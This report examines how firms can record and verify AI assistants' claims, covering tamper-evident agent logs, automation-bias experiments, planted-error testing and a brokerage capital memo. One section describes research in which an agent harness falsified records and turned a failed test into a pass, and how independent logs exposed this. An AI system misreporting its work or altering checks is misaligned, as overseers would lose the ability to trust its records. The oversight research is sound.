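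Such a trail would mainly help the brokerage identify the approved version of the assistant. The paper recommends linking a model's outputs to the decisions that rely on them, but the library records an answer mainly as a hash, with an optional short preview. Its records would not link the $250,000 figure to any check of that figure.

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their system, which records each action of an agent along with the rule that allowed it, any human approval and its effects. Each event took about 48 microseconds to record and 512 bytes to store, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, at the fees they assumed.

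They then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the final entry, but the Merkle tree caught them. Only the published roots exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people. The full system caught every change with no false alarms. This result is expected from comparing hashes, and the events were mostly simulated, so the overhead figures are more informative.

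### Entries that are false or missing

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain detects records that are false when written. The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually writes the log. The researchers made one coding agent's harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 false records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

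Records can also have gaps when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, but the records still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

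Careful reading doesn't reliably catch altered records. In a test with 115 altered records, a language model flagged 49% of them and 5% of the unaltered originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. A second model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the harness and the model outside the harness's control, then compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. Under rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were short coding jobs, so records of office work may be harder to compare.

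The second record can be wrong too. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of the model's traffic also contained the false result. A separate log of the code that the test program returned when it finished exposed the change. A faulty search tool at the brokerage could cause the same problem by passing the assistant a garbled figure. Both logs would contain that figure, and someone would have to open the filing to find the error.

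Zhao proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose an agent's log lists two emails, each with an approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can confirm from the log alone that a person approved every email. Signing the log doesn't help, because the omission changes no signed entry. Disproving the claim that a person approved every email requires only one email that the agent sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

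Zhao's method also applies to a brokerage that says its analysts check every figure before a contract is signed. The brokerage would first have to specify which contracts and dates it means, what counts as a check, and who writes each record. Its contract system could provide an independent list of signed contracts, and its web gateway could show whether an analyst's computer had opened the rule. If the log shows a check at 10:40 but the gateway shows no visit to the rule that morning, the supervisor should ask which copy the analyst used.

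### Copied text, personal accounts and vendors' logs

It is easy to lose track of where text came from when someone copies it, because an audit trail such as Part 11 requires would attribute the text to whoever pasted it. Hashes can't link the text back to the assistant's answer if that person has changed even a comma. The firm could let the assistant insert text and its identifier directly into documents, or use software to compare new paragraphs with recent answers. That comparison should work for a copied paragraph but not for a single number, since "$250,000" might appear in hundreds of answers.

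If the analyst used a personal account on a phone, the firm has no log to compare. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder doesn't capture actions that bypass it. A firm can block unapproved assistants on its own network, but that doesn't help with a phone. Labeling any paragraph without a known source "origin unknown" would be more sensible than assuming that an employee wrote it. The analyst can still check the $250,000 figure against the rule, but the firm can't find out which model produced the figure.

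Vendors often hold the model's logs, which can be useful as a second record that the firm can't alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and the copies matched the independent log exactly. To do the same, a firm needs to save each response's identifier and have a contract that gives it access for as long as it must keep its own records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that vendors who won't share full logs could provide signed references to particular entries, with hashes and a few non-sensitive details. But if the vendor deletes an entry, the reference shows only that something once existed.

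### Answers that nobody can reproduce

An inspector might want to rerun the analyst's prompt to check whether the assistant really produced the $250,000 figure. This may be impossible, because vendors retire models. They also update them, so a general model name can refer to different versions over time. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that generated the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". Even the exact version may give a different answer when rerun. Some vendors let users set a seed, a number that controls the random choice of tokens, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

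A rerun is therefore weak evidence about the original answer. If the assistant gives the wrong minimum in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will all be correct. The firm should keep the original answer. If it also expects to rerun prompts to trace the causes of errors, it could use a model whose weights it can download, and store those weights with the software that runs the model.

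### Claims that pass between agents

When one agent asks another for a figure, each may have its own log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the second agent's entry includes the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the request in that agent's log, and the limits of the authority it passed on. An investigator can follow these links backwards even if the two agents belong to different companies. In a simulated incident, a text search for the delegated action returned 13 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that entry.

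These links trace requests but don't show whether the responses are true. As with ProvenanceTrace, a figure can pass a support check against another agent's log even if nobody has compared it with its source. Each claim should therefore carry its own identifier and status, so that an unchecked figure is still labeled "unchecked" when it reaches the supervisor.

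## Does a recorded check show that someone checked?

A tamper-evident log can prove that the entry "compared with the current rule" existed before the brokerage signed its contract, but not that the analyst compared anything. The entry shows only that someone using the analyst's login pressed a button and perhaps typed a few words. In experiments, people reviewing an AI system's answers often accept wrong ones, even when the evidence is on the same screen, so a sign-off is weak evidence that a claim is right. A firm can learn more by planting errors to test its reviewers, although the results describe its reviewing in general and don't establish that the $250,000 figure is correct.

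### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

The experiment closest to an analyst's work is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people recruited online checked figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a figure that an AI system had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could see only by applying a definition, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

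Those categories fit the errors in the memo and the deviation report quite well. Writing $140,000 for $410,000 is a typing mistake, and December's capital from the wrong year is a misplaced figure. The minimum for a different kind of broker and the stability study of the older formulation are closer to the definition errors. Trained analysts would probably do better than people recruited online, but the order would probably stay the same.

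Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced experts too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists normally rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, but only 20% when the suggestion was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

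Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% of them did. The researchers put serious errors in the suggestions for one randomly chosen group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

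Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. A supervisor who receives a finished memo always sees the assistant's answer first.

The experiments measure how people respond when a mistake reaches them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers will see wrong answers less often, but they could also miss more of the ones they see if they come to expect every answer to be right.

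### Whether citations lead people to check

People say they check AI output more than they appear to. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) observed 303 participants who put their own questions to a chatbot, which added citations to some of its answers. Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. The two results are compatible because 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, and someone who checks only occasionally can truthfully say they check some of the time.

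*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar behaviour on several commercial chatbots. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%.

People trust an answer more when it has citations, whether or not they read them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, trust rose even when the links were random ones from other people's questions, though relevant links raised it more. Participants who checked the links trusted the answers less.

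Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a larger and more hopeful effect on decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an assistant's answers. When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, 78% of participants agreed with it if it cited no sources, and 68% if it did. Adding a fluent explanation to the sources, as most workplace assistants do, brought agreement back up to 77%.

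The same experiment shows that a click is weak evidence that someone checked a claim. The sources were real and mostly relevant. When the assistant was wrong, participants got the answer right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. In the other 63% of cases where they opened a source, they went along with the wrong answer, and a log of opened pages would have marked all of those cases as checked.

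Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions alone. The physicians then saw an assistant's answer with the passages it cited, had to rate whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the assistant helped.

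In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are very small, and because the researchers didn't assign the level of support at random, we can't be sure that the citations caused the difference. But these physicians had read the passages and recorded a judgment on each one. That is a thorough check by the standards of any audit trail, and in 15 cases they still dropped a right answer for a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that some passages are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer, which was also the problem with the stability study.

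### Time pressure and volume

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes reviewers rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, cites one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which they reduced it. The effect may depend on the task.

The time someone spends on a check is also a poor sign of how well they checked. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent 55 seconds on average both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, though people who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences.

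A very short review time is more informative than a long one. At 55 seconds a figure, checking a document with 40 figures takes about 37 minutes. A supervisor who opened it at 14:00 and approved it at 14:03 can't have compared every figure with its source. A firm could use its logs to find approvals that were too fast to be full checks, as long as it didn't treat slower approvals as proof of checking.

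Volume makes such approvals more likely, because assistants can write faster than people can review. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, 40 drafts would take three hours. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Nobody answered 80% of the messages, so the drafts for those messages added reading without helping anyone.

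The difficulty of checks may matter as much as their quantity. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check independently. People are therefore least likely to do a good check on the claims that most need one.

### Warnings, highlights and forced answers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Designers can try to reduce it by changing these factors, but the obvious measures have had disappointing results.

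Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with the uncertain words highlighted, and some saw reasoning without a direct answer. All three measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Only the disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less. Withholding the answer made people rely more on their own right answers, but they took much longer.

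The disclaimer's success may not carry over to the workplace, because a warning that people see four times in an experiment may have more effect than one they have seen every day for a year. Kelley and colleagues found that people dislike general warnings about AI mistakes and respond better to guidance on checking the results.

Highlighting a contradiction may work better than highlighting an uncertain word. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 83% of participants agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation was consistent, compared with 70% when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could find and point out such contradictions, but they did not test this.

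In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they called one wrong. They called fewer figures wrong and let more errors through than the other half, though accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Many review screens have the same imbalance, since "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a box that requires a reason. A fairer design would require the same effort either way, for instance by having reviewers enter the page and figure they found in the source before the software shows them the assistant's version. This would also address the problem of seeing the AI's answer first, though it needs testing.

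A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. That is a reason to consider attitudes to AI when choosing a reviewer, and perhaps not to choose the assistant's most enthusiastic user.

### Reviews that worked

Human review can remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record* cites research in which clinicians' review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

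Reviewers can also add information. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for a person to verify. The reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI system's own prediction.

In both cases, the reviewers probably had evidence that the software lacked. A doctor who corrects a note was usually in the room when the patient spoke, and a loan officer who verifies a borrower can learn things that aren't in the credit file. The supervisor who reads the memo about the smaller broker has only the memo, unless they open the filing.

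*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot collected information for specialists before they saw the patient. Software could hardly tell these physicians' notes from those of colleagues who had no such help. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

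### Deloitte's report and invented court citations

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, Fortune (2025) reported. The errors came to light because Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed them and alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025). In correspondence the department has released, a deputy secretary forwards a journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asks for an answer by the end of the day. A corrected version of the report appeared in October. Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive.

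Looking up whether a paper exists takes a minute or two, so either of the two large organisations that handled the report before Rudge read it could have found the errors. Any approvals on file at Deloitte did not keep the errors out of the report.

Courts offer many more examples. Anyone who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. According to Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, it had 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. That is about five additions a day, though some may be older decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026)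 separately identifies over 1,000 filings with invented citations and reports that the number is growing each year.

One of the first cases on Charlotin's list is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In a verification record, this would count as checking the assistant's claim against its own output. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

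Better tools haven't stopped people from filing unchecked AI output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw, a leading legal database, without confirming them. A lawyer may assume that material from a respected database has already been checked.

We can't tell from these cases how often review fails, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers wrote with AI in the same period, or how many invented citations they removed before filing. If there were 200,000 such filings, 2,184 cases would be about 1%, and if there were 20 million, about 0.01%. The list also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and it includes people who represented themselves and had no colleague to review their work. Invented citations are unusually likely to be caught in court filings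 because the other side has a motive to look up every citation, while a bank's internal memo has no opposing side. The cases do show that someone can sign a document that nobody has checked, even when the signer risks professional penalties.

### What a firm could record as proof of a check

A firm can choose from at least five kinds of proof. The effects on staff in this table are mostly reasoned guesses, because the experiments measured accuracy and not how people feel about being monitored.

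| Proof | What it shows | How staff could game it | Likely effect on staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A named person accepted responsibility at a certain time | Sign without reading | Little work, soon a habit |
| Source opened, and for how long | The page was on the screen | Open it and do something else | Feels like surveillance, and penalises people who work from a printout |
| Written reason | What the reviewer says they compared | Paste a stock phrase, or have an assistant write it | Slower, and discourages objections if only objections need a reason |
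| Independent second check | Two people reached the same result | Copy the first result, or ask the same assistant | Twice the work, and each may count on the other |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Share the answers, or flag everything | May keep people alert, but can feel like a trap |

Attestation takes the least effort, and regulators like it because it settles who is responsible. Something similar would satisfy FDA's letter to Purolea. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal under which people who sign court filings would state that their citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A more specific attestation may make some people check. "I opened the rule and found $250,000" is harder to sign falsely than "reviewed",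 because a signer who hadn't checked would have to tell a definite lie.

A written reason is more useful when someone else can test it. An inspector can't test "Looks correct", but can repeat the check in a minute if the entry reads "Paragraph (a)(2) of the version in force on 3 June gives $250,000". An assistant could produce that sentence too, so the entry proves only that the information was available, not that the reviewer read it. But if the reference is wrong, the inspector knows the entry is false.

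An independent second check is most valuable for errors that people catch fairly well. Suppose two reviewers perform like Beck and colleagues' participants and their mistakes are unrelated. Each misses 18% of typing mistakes, so both miss about 3% (0.18 × 0.18). Each misses 69% of the errors that take a definition to spot, so both miss about 48%. The real figures would probably be higher, because two people with the same training tend to misread the same rule. The second reviewer should therefore start from the source, without seeing the first reviewer's result. For the harder kind of error, one reviewer who knows capital rules well may be better than two who don't.

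### Planting false claims

Planting errors is the only one of the five methods that measures whether checking works. A firm takes true claims from real drafts, changes each one so that its source contradicts it, and mixes them with ordinary claims. Reviewers know that the firm runs such tests but not which claims are planted. The firm must keep a list of the planted claims and remove every one before anyone relies on the document.

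Suppose a firm plants 60 false claims and its reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 45/60, or 75%. With only 60 claims, luck has a large effect, so the firm should also compute a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of claims n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 60, this gives about 0.735 ± 0.107, or 63% to 84%. A firm that reported "our reviewers catch three quarters of errors" would overstate its precision. If it planted 240 claims and reviewers caught 180, the range would narrow to about 69% to 80%. Both ranges assume that each claim is an independent trial. If four people reviewed 15 planted claims each and one was careless, the uncertainty would be larger.

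The firm also needs to count the true claims that reviewers wrongly reject, since a reviewer who flagged everything would catch all 60 errors. It should report each kind of error separately too. Suppose the 60 consisted of 20 wrong digits, 20 figures from the wrong year and 20 real sources that don't apply, and reviewers caught 19, 18 and 8 of them respectively. The total would still be 45, but the firm would see that its reviewers miss 60% of the sources that don't apply, which is the kind of error in the deviation report. If it planted only wrong digits, the test would overstate how well its reviewers catch errors in general.

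Planted errors may make reviewers unusually suspicious, so that they perform better in tests than on ordinary days. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this effect may be small. They first showed some participants three wrong figures and others three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Over months, the effect could be different, and some added suspicion might be welcome. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in which those who had repeatedly encountered invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey can't show whether the encounters or the checking came first, but regular planted errors would at least give reviewers experience of finding errors.

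The 75% catch rate is specific to one group of reviewers, one kind of document and one period. As with automatic checks, the number of errors left in real documents also depends on how many there were before the review, which the test with planted errors can't measure. If 40 of an assistant's 1,000 claims are false, reviewers who catch 75% of them leave 10. Across the range of 63% to 84%, they leave between about 6 and 15.

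The firm learns even less from the test about any one claim. A 75% catch rate doesn't mean that the $250,000 has a 75% chance of being the current minimum. Reviewers could reach that rate by opening the source for three quarters of the claims and catching every error there, or by opening every source and misreading a quarter of them. In the first case, a quarter of the claims went unchecked but have the same sign-off as the rest. Logs of opened sources could help the firm tell the two cases apart. Reviewers would need more time or fewer claims in the first case, and better training in the second. To find out whether the $250,000 is right and whether the reviewer checked it, an inspector would still have to look for an entry recording where the reviewer found the figure, and then open the rule.

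## What would a sufficient record contain, and what would it cost?

An inspector who wants to find out whether anyone checked the $250,000 before the brokerage signed its contract needs an entry about that one claim, written before the signing, that leads to the evidence. Ten fields are enough for such an entry. They are drawn from the rules and research described so far. No regulator has adopted them, and a firm that filled in all ten could still break a rule that requires something else.

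### The ten fields

Four fields describe the claim: its text, as readers see it; its place, by document version and sentence; its origin, either the model and prompt or the person who wrote it; and the source passage, with its document's version. Five describe the check: what the checker compared with what, who or which software did it, when, the result, and any correction. The last field, use, records what the firm sent, signed or released in reliance on the claim, and when. If nobody checked the claim, this field must also give the reason for using it anyway and the name of whoever accepted the risk.

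| Field | Finance | Drug manufacturing | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim text | No | No | No |
| Place in the document | No | No | No |
| Origin | Preparer's name, for some communications | Preparer of the master record; user behind each electronic entry | Automatic logs, for high-risk systems |
| Source passage and version | Source of charts and tables; items an auditor tested | Original data, for laboratory tests | Input and database, for biometric matches |
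| Check made | Audits only | No | No |
| Checker | Approver, reviewer or auditor | Second signer | Biometric matches only |
| Time of the check | Yes, usually a date | Yes, usually a date | No |
| Result | Audit conclusions; serious problems found in a review | Conclusions of investigations | No |
| Correction | Changes to stored records, under one storage option | Changes to electronic records | No |
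| Use | Dates of use, for retail communications | Approval before a batch's release | No |

The rules are most consistent about recording people and dates. Section 211.186, on eCFR, requires a second person to independently check, date and sign a drug's master record, and § 211.188 of FDA's rules requires a checked, dated and signed copy for each batch. The laboratory rule on FindLaw is slightly looser. It requires the date of the test but only initials or a signature from the second reviewer. FINRA requires the approving principal's name and the date of approval.

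None of these rules requires a record of the text or location of each claim. Without those two fields, the other eight describe only a whole page, batch or test, and the inspector still has to guess which sentences the signer checked. The audit rules come closest, since they require auditors to identify the items they tested.

### The memo's record

Suppose the brokerage had kept such a record on 2 June, the day it signed the contract. The assistant drafted the memo at 10:02, and by the afternoon the record of the memo's three claims would have looked like this.

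| Field | Figure | Legal requirement | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim text | The December filing reports net capital of $410,000 | The broker must hold at least $250,000 | The broker has $160,000 to spare |
| Place | Draft 1, sentence 1 | Draft 1, sentence 2 | Draft 1, sentence 3 |
| Origin | Assistant, 10:02 | Assistant, 10:02 | Assistant, 10:02 |
| Source and version | December filing, unaudited, page 4 | Net capital rule in force on 2 June; filing, page 5 | The other two claims |
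| Check made | Compared the figure with the page | Read the rule and computed the minimum for this broker | Redid the subtraction; did not check capital since December |
| Checker | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Time | 10:31 | 10:40 | 10:42 |
| Result | Supported | Wrong | Sum wrong; current surplus unchecked |
| Correction | None | $380,000, because of the broker's debts | $30,000 |
| Use | Contract, 15:00 | Contract, 15:00 | Contract, 15:00, with the supervisor's reason |

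The assistant had found the right rule but applied only its fixed minimum. A broker of this kind may have to hold a fifteenth of certain debts instead, if that is more, and the smaller broker's debts came to $5.7 million. The third entry, the subtraction, lists the other two claims as its source, so software could flag it as soon as the analyst changed the second claim.

Nobody checked whether December's surplus still existed in June. The supervisor signed anyway and entered a reason: "Newer figures requested, not received. Trades limited to $5,000 a day until they arrive. Review by 30 June." The entry's format is adapted from the waivers that Ojewale and colleagues propose, which have an owner, a rationale, a scope and, where needed, a time limit. An inspector may think the supervisor took a foolish risk, but can see that it was a decision and not an oversight, which a blank field would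 have left unclear.

### How published designs compare

In ProvenanceTrace, Saxena and colleagues attach a status, evidence and an owner to each claim and track its position, which covers about half of the ten fields. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a more detailed design in AutoPaper, a system that drafts research papers. For each sentence, AutoPaper stores the source route, whether the citation is correct, whether the evidence supports the sentence, the version of the checking software and the next revision to make. If people also judge the sentence, the same record includes their separate verdicts, whether they agreed and the final decision. AutoPaper also records how strongly the sentence hedges, which the ten fields don't. This could be useful to a brokerage, since the loss of a word such as "unaudited" is easy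 to miss.

The best source to cite for a computed figure may be the line of code that produced it. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) links each calculated number in a news story to the script and line. The paper describes this as traceability, not correctness, because a script can compute the wrong thing.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows that such a record is practical on a small scale. Its claim ledger maps every number in the paper to a file and line. Software has confirmed that each row matches its source, but the paper lists independent human sign-off as pending. Many approval systems don't distinguish software checks from human sign-off. If the only choices are "approved" and "not approved", a figure that software has matched but nobody has read tends to be marked "approved".

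These designs include the least detail about how claims are used. A reviewer can use them to confirm that the evidence supports $380,000, but a firm that later finds an error also needs to know which contracts depended on the figure.

### Why a firm can't check everything

If 200 staff at a firm each got 20 answers a day from an assistant, with 15 claims in each answer, the firm would have 60,000 claims a day to check. At two minutes per claim, that would take 2,000 hours, but 200 people working eight hours have only 1,600, so they would fall behind even if they did nothing else. Two minutes is also optimistic for a legal requirement, since the analyst in the example spent nine minutes on the rule.

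Storage is a much smaller problem. At 2 kilobytes each, 60,000 entries take up 120 megabytes a day, or about 90 gigabytes over three years of 250 working days, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Prompts and source passages add 400 megabytes a day at 100 kilobytes per answer. Even at half a cent per message, the rate implied by the highest storage bill in SIFMA's survey, storing the entries would cost $300 a day, compared with $100,000 for the 2,000 hours at $50 an hour.

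Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the limit in general form:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items to review, L is the time each review takes and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L is larger than C, people skip some items or review each one less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

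Faster checking is only a temporary solution if the number of claims keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, the number doubles in 2.6 years, which would use up a doubling of the reviewers' capacity. Naito's main concern is institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can file. A brokerage is better placed because it can decide what its own staff must check.

### Checking at the point of reliance

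The simplest way to reduce the work is to check claims only when someone is about to act on them. Staff read many answers out of curiosity, to find a document, or to start a draft they later abandon. If one answer in ten leads to something the firm sends, signs or releases, the number of claims to check each day falls from 60,000 to 6,000, and the work falls from 2,000 hours to 200.

This fits the purpose of the record well, because it focuses on the moment when an error can do harm. But it misses informal reliance, such as when an analyst reads a figure on the screen and repeats it to a client by telephone. Agents are also a problem, because they may pass a figure to one another many times before any document exists. A firm would also have to count an agent's external actions, such as placing an order, as reliance.

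### Tiers by consequence

Two hundred hours is still an hour a day for every employee. The firm can reduce this time by sorting claims according to whether a different answer would change the decision. A different figure for the smaller broker's capital or its legal minimum would, but a different founding year probably wouldn't.

*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar rule from a mathematical model of a reviewer with a queue of work. The reviewer should check more when a draft is more likely to be wrong or a missed error would do more harm, and less when each minute of review delays more of the other tasks. A sensible reviewer will therefore check less on a busy day, so a firm that wants certain claims checked regardless has to put them in a compulsory tier.

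The risk of error differs greatly between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six tasks from financial services. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but were right on only 80% of items when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. A brokerage might therefore put calculations in a higher tier than copied names.

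Courts are choosing tiers by type of claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the cited authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. Sorting by type is cruder than judging each claim, but software can do it, and staff can't quietly move a tedious claim to a lower tier. It will still misplace some claims. For example, a broker's founding date might be put in a low tier even though it matters a great deal when a contract is open only to brokers with ten years in business.

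### What a sample can show

Checking a few claims and passing the whole document is a natural economy, and it works badly. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what such a pass is worth. Suppose a document has n claims, f of them false, and a reviewer checks b claims at random without making mistakes. The chance of missing every false claim is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

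where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. For a report with 40 claims, two of them false, a check of five misses both about 76% of the time.

The value of a pass also depends on p, the probability before the check that the document had no false claims. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If half of such reports are free of errors and the rest have two each, p is 0.5 and the result is about 57%, so the reviewer's check has moved the odds only slightly. To reach 80% under the same assumptions, the reviewer must check 5 claims in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. An assistant that pads a memo with correct background therefore makes a check of the same number of claims less informative.

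Checking the claims that matter should work better than checking claims at random, as long as the record doesn't imply that someone checked the rest. Random samples are still useful for estimating how often the assistant is wrong across the firm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb for when to stop reviewing a type of task. If the firm can tolerate an error rate of r, it needs about 3/r checks in a row with no errors. For a 1% rate, that is 300 checks, or ten hours at two minutes each. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 checks with no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

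The 300 checks must cover the same kind of task, and the firm should start again when the vendor replaces the model. The checks can't establish that any particular unchecked figure is right, so the firm should still mark its entry "unchecked".

### Automatic checks first

Software can reduce the number of claims that people have to review. Ahuja measured how much of a tool's output a person would still have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. With a plain tool, the person had to review everything, because nothing indicated which items to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence in each item, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the model recheck its own work lowered the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and met the limit in 16 of 20 configurations.

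A brokerage shouldn't count on skipping half of its claims. The memo most resembles Ahuja's task of summarising real fund filings, where the models' stated confidence was almost useless for separating right items from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 when chance is 0.5. One of the study's answer keys was also wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. The key had passed all the automatic safeguards, and Ahuja noticed the mistake only because a result looked implausible.

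A separate checker may do better than the assistant's own confidence. Hobbs and Hinson, both founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, tested it on 29,320 claims that people had labelled. GauntletScore has several models compare a claim with a document. It caught 77% of the unsupported claims and passed 82% of the supported ones. On a smaller sample, it did no better overall than the strongest of its three models alone, so its main advantage for record-keeping is that it keeps each model's reading and the passage behind it.

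If 4% of the firm's 60,000 claims were false, a checker with these rates would flag about 12,200 claims, of which only 1,850 would be false. Staff would need 407 hours to review the flags, and the checker would miss about 550 false claims. GauntletScore settled a fifth of the claims it checked with its two cheapest models and was right on 98.7% of those, but this reduces computing costs more than staff time.

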